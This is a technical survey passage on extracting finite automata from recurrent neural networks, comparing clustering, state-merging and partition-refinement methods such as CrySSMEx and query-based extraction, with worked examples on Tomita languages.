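The method needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a hidden state in one cluster and a hidden state in the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean.

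Suppose a network with one neuron has the hidden states 0, 0.15, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.90. Single, average and complete linkage all join 0 and 0.15 first. The distance from this cluster to 0.33 is then 0.18 with single linkage, 0.255 with average linkage and 0.33 with complete linkage. Since 0.33 and 0.60 are 0.27 apart, complete linkage joins those two next, while the other two rules add 0.33 to the first cluster.

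| Linkage | Heights of the four joins | Clusters before the last join |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.15, 0.18, 0.27, 0.30 | {0, 0.15, 0.33, 0.60} and {0.90} |
| Complete | 0.15, 0.27, 0.57, 0.90 | {0, 0.15} and {0.33, 0.60, 0.90} |
| Average | 0.15, 0.255, 0.30, 0.59 | {0, 0.15, 0.33} and {0.60, 0.90} |

If the network accepts above a threshold of 0.5, only average linkage separates the accepted hidden states from the rejected ones. This is luck, because complete linkage would be right with a threshold of 0.25, and single linkage with 0.75.

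Single linkage can recover long, thin clusters that k-means would split. Suppose the hidden states of one automaton state are spread from 0 to 0.6 at intervals of 0.01, and those of another lie between 0.7 and 0.72 at the same spacing. Single linkage forms each group at a height of 0.01 and joins the two at 0.1. However, a few stray hidden states in the gap can make it join them at a much lower height. All three rules also require the distance between every pair of hidden states, or about 50 million distances for a sample of 10,000.

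### What the early trees showed

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. The grammar uses five letters, each in two places with different continuations, so the current letter is not enough to predict the next one. They counted a letter as predicted if its output neuron was above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it. After training on 60,000 strings, the network made no errors on 70,000 random strings, 0.3 per cent of them grammatical, or on another 20,000 grammatical strings.

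They then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis on the hidden states from a small set of strings. The main branches of the tree matched the nodes of the grammar, regardless of the current letter. Each main branch divided further according to the path taken to the node. At the last node, for example, strings ending in VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate groups. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, likewise found that the hidden states encode information about the entire path. Cutting the tree at the right height therefore gives one cluster per node, while cutting it lower gives several per node.

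The match between the hidden states and the grammar's nodes depended on the network being small. When Cleeremans and colleagues used more hidden neurons than the task required, the network could perform just as well even if its hidden states did not clearly separate the nodes. The hidden states tended to keep more information about the path through the grammar.

Sometimes the network needs the information in small differences between hidden states. In another experiment, the researchers limited strings to eight letters and trained a network with 15 hidden neurons on 21 of the 43 legal strings. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be V or P. After TSSSXXV it can only be V, because P would make the string too long. The two strings lead to the same node of the original grammar but belong to different Nerode classes under the length limit. The network learned to tell them apart using small differences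 between their hidden states. A cut that ignored these differences would suit the original grammar but be wrong for the limited one, and the tree doesn't show which case applies.

In 1990 Elman applied the same kind of analysis to a network with 150 hidden neurons that predicted the next word in sentences of two or three words. He averaged the hidden states for each of the 29 words over all its contexts and clustered the averages. The tree separated verbs from nouns and animate nouns from inanimate ones. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, as Elman acknowledged. A hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so averaging could produce such groups even in an untrained network.

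These trees are not automata, because they omit the transitions. Suppose one network's hidden state is near 0.1 after strings that end in 0 and near 0.9 after strings that end in 1. A second network's hidden state is near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number. The two networks could have identical trees, but symbol 1 leads from the cluster near 0.9 back to itself in the first network and to the cluster near 0.1 in the second.

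As Jacobsson points out, the researchers who did the early analyses knew the grammar and could label the clusters with its states. Someone extracting an automaton without knowing the grammar needs another way to decide where to cut the tree.

### Merging until the labels conflict

Alquezar and Sanfeliu (1994), in *A Hybrid Connectionist-Symbolic Approach to Regular Grammatical Inference*, used the labels of the training strings to make this decision. Their method starts from a prefix tree, an automaton with one state, or node, for every beginning of a training string. The string 110, for instance, contributes nodes for the empty string, 1, 11 and 110. The procedure has four steps:

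1. Build the prefix tree. Label a node accepting if its string is a positive training example, rejecting if it is a negative one, and unknown if it is not in the training set.
2. Run the trained network on the strings and attach to each node the hidden state that the network reaches there.
3. Merge the two nodes whose hidden states are closest.
4. Repeat step 3 until the next merge would contradict a label.

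Before any merging, the prefix tree classifies every training string correctly, but it has no transitions for strings that continue beyond its branches. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which lets the automaton read strings of any length.

The user only has to choose how to measure the distance between clusters. Unlike k-means, the method guarantees a consistent automaton, one that classifies every training string correctly. This is the smallest consistent automaton that this kind of clustering can reach, though a smaller one may exist.

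Labels can rule out a merge even when the two nodes have the same label. In Tomita language 4 (strings without 000), suppose the training set contains the empty string, 0 and 00 as positive examples and 000 as a negative one. The nodes for the empty string and 0 are both accepting, but they cannot be merged, however close their hidden states are. Symbol 0 leads from the empty string to 0 and from 0 to 00, so the merged node would have two transitions on 0, one to itself and one to 00. A deterministic automaton allows only one, so 00 would have to join the merged node, and then 000 would too for the same reason. This is impossible because 000 is rejecting and the other nodes are accepting. If 000 were missing from the training set, the labels would not prevent the merge.

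The check also helps when distance is misleading. The two-neuron network with the updates h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x and v′ = 10h accepts strings that end in 1, but its second neuron varies widely without affecting any decision. The prefix tree for the four strings of length 2 has seven nodes, with only four different hidden states:

| Nodes | Hidden state (h, v) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| empty, 0, 00 | (0, 0) | reject |
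| 1, 01 | (0.8, 0) | accept |
| 10 | (0.16, 8) | reject |
| 11 | (0.96, 8) | accept |

Nodes with identical hidden states merge first. The closest remaining pairs are 0.8 apart: (0, 0) with (0.8, 0), and (0.16, 8) with (0.96, 8). Merging by distance alone would combine the nodes in each pair, as k-means does with k = 2, and would mix accepted and rejected strings. Neither merge is allowed, because the nodes in each pair have different labels.

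As Jacobsson describes the method, it stops here, leaving four states, and those for 10 and 11 have no outgoing transitions. A method that skipped the forbidden pairs and continued would next merge (0, 0) with (0.16, 8) and (0.8, 0) with (0.96, 8), even though each pair is about 8 apart, and this would give the correct two-state automaton. But if the training set has few labels, almost any merge is allowed, so skipping forbidden pairs and continuing can join hidden states that the network treats differently. A limit on distance reduces this risk.

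Kolen objected that hidden states that start close together can diverge later. Label checks partly address this because they depend on how strings continue, but only as far as the prefix tree extends.

A later study by Alquezar, Sanfeliu and others, which Jacobsson reviews, applied the method to at least 15 regular languages and two types of network. On average, the extracted automata performed significantly better than the networks. One would hope for this result, since the labels come from the language itself and can correct the network's mistakes. For the same reason, the automaton may be less faithful to the network.

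### Merging hidden states that point the same way

Merrill and Tsilivis take their labels from the network instead, which makes fidelity the goal. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample new strings of length 10, each with an equal chance of being a member of the language or a random string.
2. Build a prefix tree from them. At each node, record the network's hidden state and its decision to accept or reject.
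3. Merge two nodes if they have the same label and the cosine of the angle between their hidden states is above 1 − κ. The merged node takes over the transitions of both and keeps the hidden state of one of them.
4. Minimize the result.

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Merrill and Tsilivis normally set κ to 0.01, which allows an angle of up to about 8 degrees. The user has to choose κ in advance, but not the number of states.

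They justify using the angle by appealing to saturation, the tendency of trained tanh neurons to settle near −1 or 1. If all 100 neurons in a network are exactly −1 or 1, two hidden states that differ in m neurons have a cosine of 1 − 2m/100. A difference in one neuron lowers the cosine to 0.98, so with κ = 0.01 only identical hidden states can merge.

Real networks are only approximately saturated. Scale each hidden state and its saturated version to length 1, and suppose they are at most ε apart. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two hidden states that pass the cosine test have the same saturated version if

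√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

where d is the number of hidden neurons. For d = 100 and κ = 0.01, this holds as long as ε is below about 0.029. They did not need to measure ε in their experiments, because a very small κ followed by minimization worked well enough.

Merrill and Tsilivis's label check is weaker than the one in the example with 000, because it compares only the labels of the two nodes. If the nodes for the empty string and 0 pass the cosine test, they merge, and the merged node gets two transitions on 0, one of which loops back to it. Merrill and Tsilivis allow this because any nondeterministic finite automaton has an equivalent DFA. But the loop creates an accepting path for 000, which the prefix tree rejected. They say the check guarantees that merging preserves the decisions on the sampled strings, but in a case like this, preserving them depends on κ.

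The results for language 2, which consists of repetitions of 10, depend heavily on κ. With κ = 0.5, too many nodes merged, and the resulting two-state automaton accepted only the empty string, so it rejected 10, which the network accepts. With κ = 0.4, the automaton was correct and almost minimal. A very strict threshold also gave a correct automaton, but with many redundant states, which minimization then removed. Too strict a threshold, like too large a k, is therefore usually the safer mistake, provided that enough nodes still merge to create the necessary loops.

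For the main comparison, Merrill and Tsilivis built prefix trees from 300 strings and tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. They repeated this with five different samples. State merging found the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6, as did k-means with k = 20. On language 7, where k-means failed, state merging averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy and found the exact automaton in three of the five runs. One possible reason is that their version of k-means decides by majority vote whether a cluster accepts, so accepted and rejected hidden states can share a cluster, while the label check in state merging keeps them apart.

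More strings improved the results. Without merging, a prefix tree rejects every string in the language that it doesn't already contain. For language 5 (even numbers of both symbols), about 25 strings were enough to merge the tree into the correct automaton. For language 7, the correct automaton first appeared with 135 strings, but the method didn't find it every time even with 500. These samples are much smaller than the 100,000 strings of length 100 on which the networks had trained.

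Longer training also made extraction easier, even after the networks had stopped making errors. All of them reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out strings within one or two epochs, and Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. The network for language 6 had 100 per cent accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton after 20. On languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging but before minimization also tended to fall with further training, apart from some sudden jumps.

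They call this implicit merging, meaning that training itself brings together hidden states that represent the same automaton state. They tentatively attribute this to the weights continuing to grow, which pushes the tanh neurons' outputs closer to −1 and 1. Van Rossem and Saxe later saw hidden states merge in ReLU networks, which don't saturate, so saturation cannot be the only cause. Continuing to train a network after it reaches 100 per cent accuracy may produce a cleaner automaton.

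### Networks that read real numbers

A prefix tree works well when many strings share their beginnings. If the inputs are real numbers, such as measurements, two sequences rarely begin with exactly the same number, so almost every sequence gets its own branch. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts state merging to such inputs and extracts a lattice automaton, whose transitions carry sets of inputs instead of single symbols. In the experiments, these sets are intervals, or boxes when the input has several dimensions.

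The user first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes, for example negative numbers and all others. This partition is separate from that of the hidden states. A node in the prefix tree has at most one outgoing transition per class, and the interval on that transition grows to include each new value. In one of the paper's examples, four sequences that begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3 all follow the same transition, whose interval becomes 1.4 to 3.39. Each node also stores the smallest box that contains all the hidden states the network reached there.

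Sharing transitions can produce a conflict before any merging starts. If two sequences pass through the same classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the classes are too coarse, and the user has to try a finer division.

Slimi and colleagues then give each pair of nodes a score. If one node is accepting and the other is not, the score is 2. Otherwise it is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the centres of their boxes. Two nodes merge if their score is below a chosen distance d, and the merged node gets the smallest box that contains both old boxes. Because 1 minus a cosine is never more than 2, nodes with different labels get the highest possible score and cannot merge at any useful value of d. The rule is almost the same as that of Merrill and Tsilivis, with d in the role of κ, except that the centre of a box can move after a merge, so later merges depend on all the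 hidden states collected so far.

The resulting automaton accepts every sampled sequence that the network accepted. It may also accept sequences that the network rejects, because merging adds paths. It may reject sequences that the network accepts if the sample was too small to include the transitions for those sequences.

Neither kind of error occurred in the tests. For networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, Slimi and colleagues report 100 per cent fidelity and minimal automata in every case, including language 7, after a few seconds of computation. These figures correct those in an earlier workshop version, which had errors in the merging and minimization code. The results are only loosely comparable with those of Merrill and Tsilivis, because the networks were different and only Merrill and Tsilivis report how results varied over repeated samples.

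The researchers also created versions of the seven languages for real numbers between −10 and 10, in which negative numbers stand for one symbol and the rest stand for the other. Fidelity was again 100 per cent, and the automata were the same sizes as before. This shows that the method can handle an infinite alphabet when the input classes suit the task. But dividing the inputs at 0 turns each language back into an ordinary Tomita language, so the benchmark doesn't test the harder problem of finding suitable classes. The right classes may not be known in advance for measurements such as those in time-series forecasting, which Slimi and colleagues name as a future application.

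## Partitions revised when they produce conflicts

Most of the methods described so far choose a partition and keep it even when it produces conflicts. The grid search doesn't detect them, and Wang and colleagues settled them by majority vote. A conflict shows where the partition is wrong, because it consists of two hidden states that share a region but behave differently. Several methods use this information to move, add or remove a boundary, and then extract the automaton again.

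An output conflict has only one remedy, which is a new boundary between the accepted and the rejected hidden state. A transition conflict has two. If a symbol sends two hidden states in region A to regions B and C, one can either split A or merge B and C. The one-neuron network h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x, which accepts the strings that end in 1, has examples of both:

- With cuts at 0.18 and 0.5, symbol 0 leads from the top region to either side of the lower cut. The network treats both sides alike, so it is right to merge them.
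- With a single cut at 0.9, symbol 1 leads from the lower region to both regions. Merging them would leave nothing to separate accepted strings from rejected ones, so the right remedy is to split the lower region between 0 and 0.8.

### Moving the cuts on single neurons

Watrous and Kuhn used an early method of this kind on second-order networks with three hidden neurons. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of strings and record its hidden states.
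2. For each hidden neuron, make a histogram of its values and put a cut halfway between each pair of neighbouring peaks. A region is a combination of intervals, one per neuron.
3. Follow the strings through the regions and enter each transition in a table. If a transition conflict occurs, move or remove cuts so that the two next regions become one, and begin this step again.
4. At the end of each string, mark the region as accepting if the output neuron is at least 0.9, rejecting if it is at most 0.1, and uncertain otherwise. If the region already has a different mark, move or add cuts to divide it, and go back to step 3.

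If no set of cuts gets through all the strings, Watrous and Kuhn conclude that the network may not have a finite-state interpretation.

They always resolve a transition conflict by merging. This makes sense when the partition is very fine, because many conflicts then come from unnecessary cuts like the one at 0.18. Their initial partition is fine because their histograms have bins of zero width, so every distinct value can be a peak.

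The same rule can fail on a coarse partition. Suppose a network has learned Tomita language 4 (strings without 000), and the partition has only two regions, one for accepted and one for rejected hidden states. From the accepting region, the symbol 0 leads to the rejecting region after 00 but back to the accepting region after a 1. Merging the two regions removes this transition conflict but creates an output conflict, because the merged region contains both accepted and rejected states. Splitting it by those decisions restores the original partition, and the two steps repeat forever unless someone chooses a different split. Jacobsson finds the description of the splitting step somewhat vague and suspects that the step may need help from the user.

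Watrous and Kuhn mostly ran a simpler version with a single threshold θ. It keeps an initially empty list of reference vectors. A new hidden state belongs to a reference vector's region if each of its components is within θ of the corresponding component of that vector. Otherwise, the state becomes a new reference vector with its own region. Raising θ merges regions, and lowering it splits them.

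On the one-neuron network, θ = 0.25 gives two regions, around 0 and 0.8, and the correct two-state automaton. With θ = 0.1, the hidden states 0.16 and 0.96 also become reference vectors, and the automaton has four states, which minimization reduces to two. With θ = 0.85, the hidden states 0 and 0.8 share a region but have different outputs, and this conflict means that θ is too high.

The table lists the results. The network for language 4 learned from a random tenth of the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less, and the other networks learned from Tomita's much smaller training sets. "Minimal" describes the automaton before any separate minimization.

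| Language | Network's accuracy up to length 10 | θ | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | correct and minimal |
| 1 | 100% | 0.06 | correct, not minimal |
| 1 | 99.9% | not given | accepts 1ⁿ only for n below 8 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.0003 | correct except for one state wrongly marked as accepting |
| 2 | 100% | 0.00001 | correct and minimal |
| 2 | 100% | 0.0022 | correct, not minimal |
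| 4 | 100% | histogram cuts instead | correct and minimal |

Every network that classified all the short strings correctly thus gave a correct automaton, but the test covered only five such networks and three of the simplest languages. The successful thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, so the value that works for one network can't be used to choose the value for another. For the second network in the table, no choice of cuts gave the minimal automaton.

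That network also failed on a string of 100 ones, because its hidden neurons began to oscillate after about 30 symbols. The automaton extracted from it accepts the string, so it matches the language better than it matches the network. The fourth network, by contrast, misclassified a third of the strings, but the fault was in a single state of its automaton, which a person could correct by hand.

### Starting again from random centres

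In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) discarded the whole partition when it produced conflicts. They divided the hidden-state space among a set of centres that started in random positions. According to Jacobsson, they repeated this from new random positions until the automaton was deterministic.

Each restart ignores the information from the last conflict about where a boundary should go. If one start in ten gives a partition without conflicts, the method needs ten starts on average. If no arrangement of the centres avoids conflicts, the method never ends, and it has no way to distinguish this case from a series of unlucky starts.

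Restarting works best when the hidden states form tight clusters, because many different starts then lead to the same regions. Manolios and Fanelli observed that their networks could become true finite automata if trained for long enough, since the hidden states settled on attractors. Many of the networks correctly classified every test string, in tests with strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

### Splitting where the next step is uncertain

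Jacobsson's own method, the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor or CrySSMEx, uses both remedies for a transition conflict. It splits regions in which the network's next step is uncertain, and merges regions that no recorded behaviour tells apart. The user doesn't have to choose a threshold or a number of regions, and the same data always give the same result. The steps are as follows:

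1. Run the network on a set of strings. For every symbol, record the hidden state before it, the symbol itself, the output, and the hidden state after it. Treat the whole space as one region.
2. For each region and symbol, count how often each combination of output and next region occurs. The shares are the transition probabilities of a stochastic machine.
3. In each region, find the symbol with the most uncertain output, and label the hidden states in which the network read this symbol with the output that followed. If all the outputs are certain but a next region is not, use the symbol with the most uncertain next region, and label the hidden states with the region that followed.
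4. Split the region so that hidden states with different labels are in different parts.
5. Count again, and merge the states that no recorded continuation tells apart.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every output and every next region is certain.

Entropy measures the uncertainty and is 0 when only one outcome occurs. If the network never read a symbol in some region, all the probabilities for that symbol are 0, because there is no evidence about what would happen. The probabilities can therefore add up to less than 1, which makes the machine "substochastic".

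To split the region in step 4, the method calculates the mean of the hidden states with each label and assigns every hidden state in the region to the nearest mean. If a part still contains hidden states with different labels, the method splits it again in the same way. Finally, it joins all parts with the same label. It stores these splits in a tree, so it can find the region of a new hidden state by comparing that state with a few means at each level.

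For an example, we need a language slightly harder than the strings that end in 1. We keep the update h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x, but let the network accept only if h is above 0.98. It then accepts exactly the strings that end in 111. Suppose we record what it does on all eight strings of length 3. Just before it reads each symbol, its hidden state is 0, 0.16, 0.8 or 0.96.

In the first round there is one region. After a 0 the network always rejects, but after a 1 it rejects 11 times and accepts once, so the entropy for symbol 1 is about 0.41 bits. The method labels the hidden states 0, 0.16 and 0.8 "reject" and 0.96 "accept". The means of the two groups are 0.32 and 0.96, which puts the boundary at 0.64, with 0.8 on the wrong side. The method therefore splits the upper part at 0.88, halfway between 0.8 and 0.96, and joins the piece from 0.64 to 0.88 to the lower part, which leaves a single cut at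 0.88.

In the second round all the outputs are certain, but symbol 1 sends states in the lower region to different regions. States 0 and 0.16 stay in the lower region, while 0.8 goes to the upper one. The means of these two groups are 0.08 and 0.8, so the new cut is halfway between them, at 0.44. The resulting three regions have no conflicts, so the method stops. The extracted machine counts the 1s at the end of the string, up to two, and accepts if another 1 follows. It is a Mealy machine, with its outputs on the transitions. A DFA for this language needs a fourth state for strings that end in 111.

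Merging is harder than in ordinary minimization because some transitions are missing. Suppose states A and C give different outputs after symbol 1, and there is no record of what B does after a 1. B could be equivalent to A or to C, but not to both. Jacobsson merges two states only if they have exactly the same set of possible equivalents, which keeps A, B and C apart. He describes this rule as one of several possible rules, and he had no proof that the algorithm always gives the intended result.

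### What CrySSMEx found

Jacobsson tested the method on 100 simple recurrent networks with two hidden neurons that had learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of strings aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. This language isn't regular, but the strings in the test had n between 1 and 10, so a finite machine can predict them. All 100 extracted machines had eleven states, enough to track between 0 and 10 b's still to come, and they reproduced the networks' outputs on all the recorded strings. The method took nine or ten rounds. An equal-interval grid usually needed at least 40 intervals per neuron, or 1,600 cells, to match the networks, and gave between 25 and 70 states.

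He also applied it to an untrained network with 1,000 hidden neurons and random weights between −0.01 and 0.01. He ran the network on 10,000 random binary inputs and recorded only whether the output neuron's value rose, fell or stayed the same. After six rounds the machine had 19 states and reproduced every recorded output. A grid with two intervals per neuron would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. The method can therefore handle many neurons, but this network was an easy case because its small weights make the update a strong contraction, so the effect of earlier inputs soon fades. With larger random weights, the machine sometimes seemed to grow without limit.

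A system whose state is a single number can be harder to describe with a finite automaton than a network of 1,000 neurons. Jacobsson ran the method on the update s′ = as(1 − s), again recording only whether s rose, fell or stayed the same. With a = 3.5, the values repeat in a cycle and two states are enough. He also tried six values of a from 3.7 to 4, for which the update is chaotic, meaning that sequences starting from nearby values move apart until they are unrelated. In these cases, the number of states grew exponentially from round to round. The larger machines predicted more steps before their first mistake, but each additional correct step required more states than the last.

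Later work applied CrySSMEx to echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the weights of later layers. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, used a network with 1,000 recurrent neurons that predicted the next word in sentences made from a 30-word vocabulary. In the training sentences, male nouns such as "boy" were always objects and female nouns were always subjects. On 200 test sentences with these roles reversed, such as "boys that see girl like woman", the network made only grammatical predictions.

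The extracted machines showed how the network made its predictions. The researchers reduced the network's output to five word classes and adapted the method to extract Moore machines, which assign an output to each state. After one round of splitting, the machine had five states, one for each class. It predicted "that" after almost every noun, which is always grammatical because a relative clause can follow any noun. The next machine had seven states and also distinguished singular from plural subjects. Later machines, with dozens of states, matched the network more closely but were hard to read, and many of their states were based on very few observations. The method stopped after 38 rounds.

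This version merged states more freely than the original. If state B could be equivalent to A and also to C, it merged all three, even when A and C were known to differ. No evidence distinguishes a state without outgoing transitions from any other state, so a single such state could cause every state to merge, although this did not happen in these experiments.

Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, compared two echo state networks on a similar task, one with random input weights and one with input weights adjusted to the training sentences. The adjusted network generalized much better to nouns in new roles and gave a small, readable machine. The network with random weights gave a huge machine, and its hidden-state space broke up into many small fragments. A large machine can therefore be a sign of poor learning as well as of a bad partition.

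Frank and Jacobsson also note that because the splitting step relies on means, a few outliers can misplace a boundary, and the method then needs many extra splits to correct it. They suggest that support vector machines might improve this step.

### Splitting only when the network confirms a difference

Weiss and colleagues use support vector machines and require stronger evidence before they split a region. They build one automaton from the partition and a second, minimal one with a query-learning algorithm, which tests strings on the network and revises its automaton whenever a mistake is found. Both automata read the same strings, and a conflict arises when two strings u and v lead to the same region of the partition but to different states of the second automaton.

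Since the second automaton is minimal, there is a continuation z after which it accepts one of uz and vz and rejects the other. The partition's automaton must make the same decision on both, because it is in the same state after u and v. At least one of the two automata is therefore wrong, and running the network on uz and vz shows which:

- If the network disagrees with the second automaton on either string, the learning algorithm revises that automaton and the partition stays as it is.
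- If the network agrees with it on both strings, then u and v belong to different Nerode classes of the network's language. Their hidden states must not share a region, so the region has to be split.

On the one-neuron network, such a test could not produce the cut at 0.18, because that cut separates only hidden states that the network treats alike. CrySSMEx, however, can split a region because of a difference that turns out not to matter, and then removes the surplus states by merging.

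The split should separate the hidden state that caused the conflict from the hidden states that earlier strings reached in the same region. Weiss and colleagues make the split with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. In the version they use, the influence of each point fades with distance, so the boundary can curve around a group of hidden states. Each split adds exactly one region and leaves the rest of the partition unchanged. The new boundary may not separate all the hidden states it should, but it always separates some of them, and later conflicts can lead to further splits.

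The evidence shows that particular hidden states differ, but not where the boundary between them belongs. If the only evidence is that 0 and 0.8 differ, for example, the boundary falls at 0.4. This happens to be correct for the one-neuron network, but in another network a boundary chosen this way might split a cluster.

Starting with a single region creates a different risk, which is that two very small automata can agree before either has been tested on a difficult string. Weiss and colleagues therefore use a cruder method for the first split, one that produces many more regions. They find up to ten neurons on which the conflicting hidden states differ most and cut each at the midpoint, which gives up to 1,024 regions. They also test a few extra strings before accepting an automaton. When they reduced the first split to one neuron and left out the extra tests, the method often returned automata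 with too few states, and accuracy fell sharply.

With these precautions, it found the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages in less than a second, from GRUs with hidden size 50. In the experiments with random automata, how well a network had learned mattered more than its size. LSTMs with hidden size 50 had learned the ten-state languages less well than those with hidden size 500, reaching only 91 per cent accuracy on average. Extraction from the smaller LSTMs usually reached the 30-second limit, and the resulting automata averaged 68 states instead of ten and agreed with the networks on 88 per cent of strings of length 100.

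*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) lists the correspondence between the automaton's states and regions of the hidden-state space as a strength of this approach. This correspondence holds once the two automata agree. If time runs out first, Weiss and colleagues return the second automaton because they found it more accurate than the one from the partition, but its states may not match any regions.

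### Triggers, boundaries and termination

| Method | What triggers a change | What changes | Shape of the boundaries | What can prevent it from ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watrous and Kuhn | any conflict on the recorded strings | merges after a transition conflict, splits after an output conflict | perpendicular to one neuron's axis | merges and splits that undo each other |
| Manolios and Fanelli | an automaton that is not deterministic | the whole partition | between neighbouring centres | no arrangement of centres without conflicts |
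| CrySSMEx | an uncertain output or next region | splits uncertain regions, merges equivalent ones | flat pieces between means; a region can be in several parts | merges and splits that undo each other |
| Weiss and colleagues | a conflict that the network confirms | splits one region | curved | a network whose language is not regular |

None of the four methods is certain to end, though for different reasons. CrySSMEx works on a fixed, finite set of recorded hidden states, and each successful split separates some of them. Splitting alone would eventually stop, at the latest when every hidden state had its own region, but merging removes this guarantee. When Jacobsson recorded only ten aⁿbⁿ strings of each length instead of 200, the method sometimes returned to an earlier machine and repeated the same rounds. His program now stops when it detects such a loop, or skips the merge that would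 cause it. Skipping the merge gave machines that still matched the network but had more than eleven states.

Weiss and colleagues never merge regions, but their method can always try new strings, so no finite sample limits the number of splits. If the network's language is non-regular, it has infinitely many Nerode classes, and the method can keep finding genuine differences forever. They therefore limit the time or the number of regions.

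An extraction method can also stop with a wrong automaton. One example is again the version of the one-neuron network that also rejects strings ending in six or more 1s. If CrySSMEx has records only of strings of up to five symbols, the network in those records rejects after every 0 and accepts after every 1, so CrySSMEx stops with a one-state Mealy machine that wrongly accepts 111111. The method of Weiss and colleagues could also settle on the automaton for strings that end in 1. It would then depend on its extra tests to catch the error. For small languages, these were 100 random strings of up to ten symbols, which would have about an even chance of including one that ends in six 1s.

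## Reading transitions, resolving conflicts and minimizing

After dividing the hidden-state space into regions, a method finds the transitions between them by search or by sampling. Search takes one representative per region, such as a cluster centre or the first hidden state to arrive there, and runs the network from it for one step on every symbol. Sampling runs the network on a set of strings and counts how often each symbol moves the hidden state from one region to another.

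Search always gives a complete and deterministic automaton, but sampling guarantees neither property. The counts can contain transition conflicts, and if the network never reads some symbol while it is in a region, the table has no entry for that region and symbol.

### Transitions that no real string uses

If a network classifies strings over 0 and 1, any string is a possible input, so all the transitions that search finds are relevant. But a network that predicts the next symbol may read only sequences of a particular kind. One of Elman's test languages, for example, consists of the words "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. A predictor for this language needs seven states, one between words and six inside them. Only nine transitions occur: three from the state between words and one from each of the others. Search tries all six letters from all seven states, which makes 42 transitions.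 The other 33 lead to hidden states that the network never entered during training.

These extra transitions can make the automaton larger. They may lead to new regions, which become new states that minimization cannot discard because some string reaches them. They can also prevent minimization from merging two states that behave identically on every real sequence.

Jacobsson and Ziemke measured the effect in 2003 on 300 networks with two hidden neurons, 100 for each of three prediction tasks. The tasks were the six-letter language, a binary sequence in which every third symbol depends on the two before it, and a sequence of strings 0ⁿ1ⁿ with n up to 10. All the networks predicted every predictable symbol correctly. Search on an equal-interval grid involved the most irrelevant work on the six-letter language. As the grid became finer, the minimized automata seemed to settle on a single machine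 for 84 per cent of the networks on the binary task, but for only 2 per cent on the six-letter language and 5 per cent on 0ⁿ1ⁿ.

This result limits the usefulness of a test that Blair and Pollack proposed, in which an automaton that keeps growing on finer grids suggests a non-regular language. The six-letter language is regular, and the networks had learned to predict it perfectly, but the automata extracted from them rarely settled at a fixed size as the grid became finer.

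### Majority vote

Suppose a network reads 30 strings, and a partition into three regions gives these counts:

| From | Symbol | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| A | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has a conflict and the last has a gap. The simplest way to resolve the conflict is to keep the most frequent transition, from A to B, and discard the other. Wang and colleagues used this rule. In this example, it also removes C and its gap from the automaton, because no other transition leads to C.

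The automaton now differs from the network on 10 per cent of these transitions, which is harmless if B and C are equivalent. The size of the minority doesn't indicate how much harm the conflict does. On the one-neuron network h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x, the cut at 0.18 creates a harmless conflict that is split about evenly on random strings. But even a 1 per cent conflict can cause serious errors if the rare transition leads to a dead state.

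If B and C are not equivalent, the errors can compound. Suppose a string offers n occasions for this transition, and on each one the network has an independent 10 per cent chance of going to C while the automaton goes to B. The probability that the automaton has followed the network every time is 0.9ⁿ. The effect on the final decision depends on how long a mistake lasts:

| Occasions (n) | Agreement if a mistake is permanent | Agreement if a second mistake cancels the first | Agreement if the next symbol corrects a mistake |
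|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 90% |

Mistakes are permanent if C is a dead state that the automaton fails to enter. In a task like parity, they cancel in pairs because each one swaps even and odd. The last column applies when the string ends right after such a transition and later symbols have corrected every earlier mistake, as happens in a network whose state depends only on the last few symbols.

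Independence is a simplification, because the network is deterministic and whether it goes to B or C depends on the earlier symbols. Some strings may take the rare transition every time, and others may never take it.

### Start and accepting states

The start state is the region that contains the network's initial hidden state. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks read a special marker at the beginning of each string, so the start state in their k-means baseline is the cluster the network enters after reading this marker.

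With search, a state accepts if the network accepts at its representative. With sampling, the usual rule is again a majority vote, taken over the hidden states in the region. Some networks classify a string only after reading an end marker. For these, a state should accept if the end marker takes the network from there to an accepted hidden state.

The votes can come from the network's decisions or, at a possible cost in fidelity, from the correct labels of the training strings.

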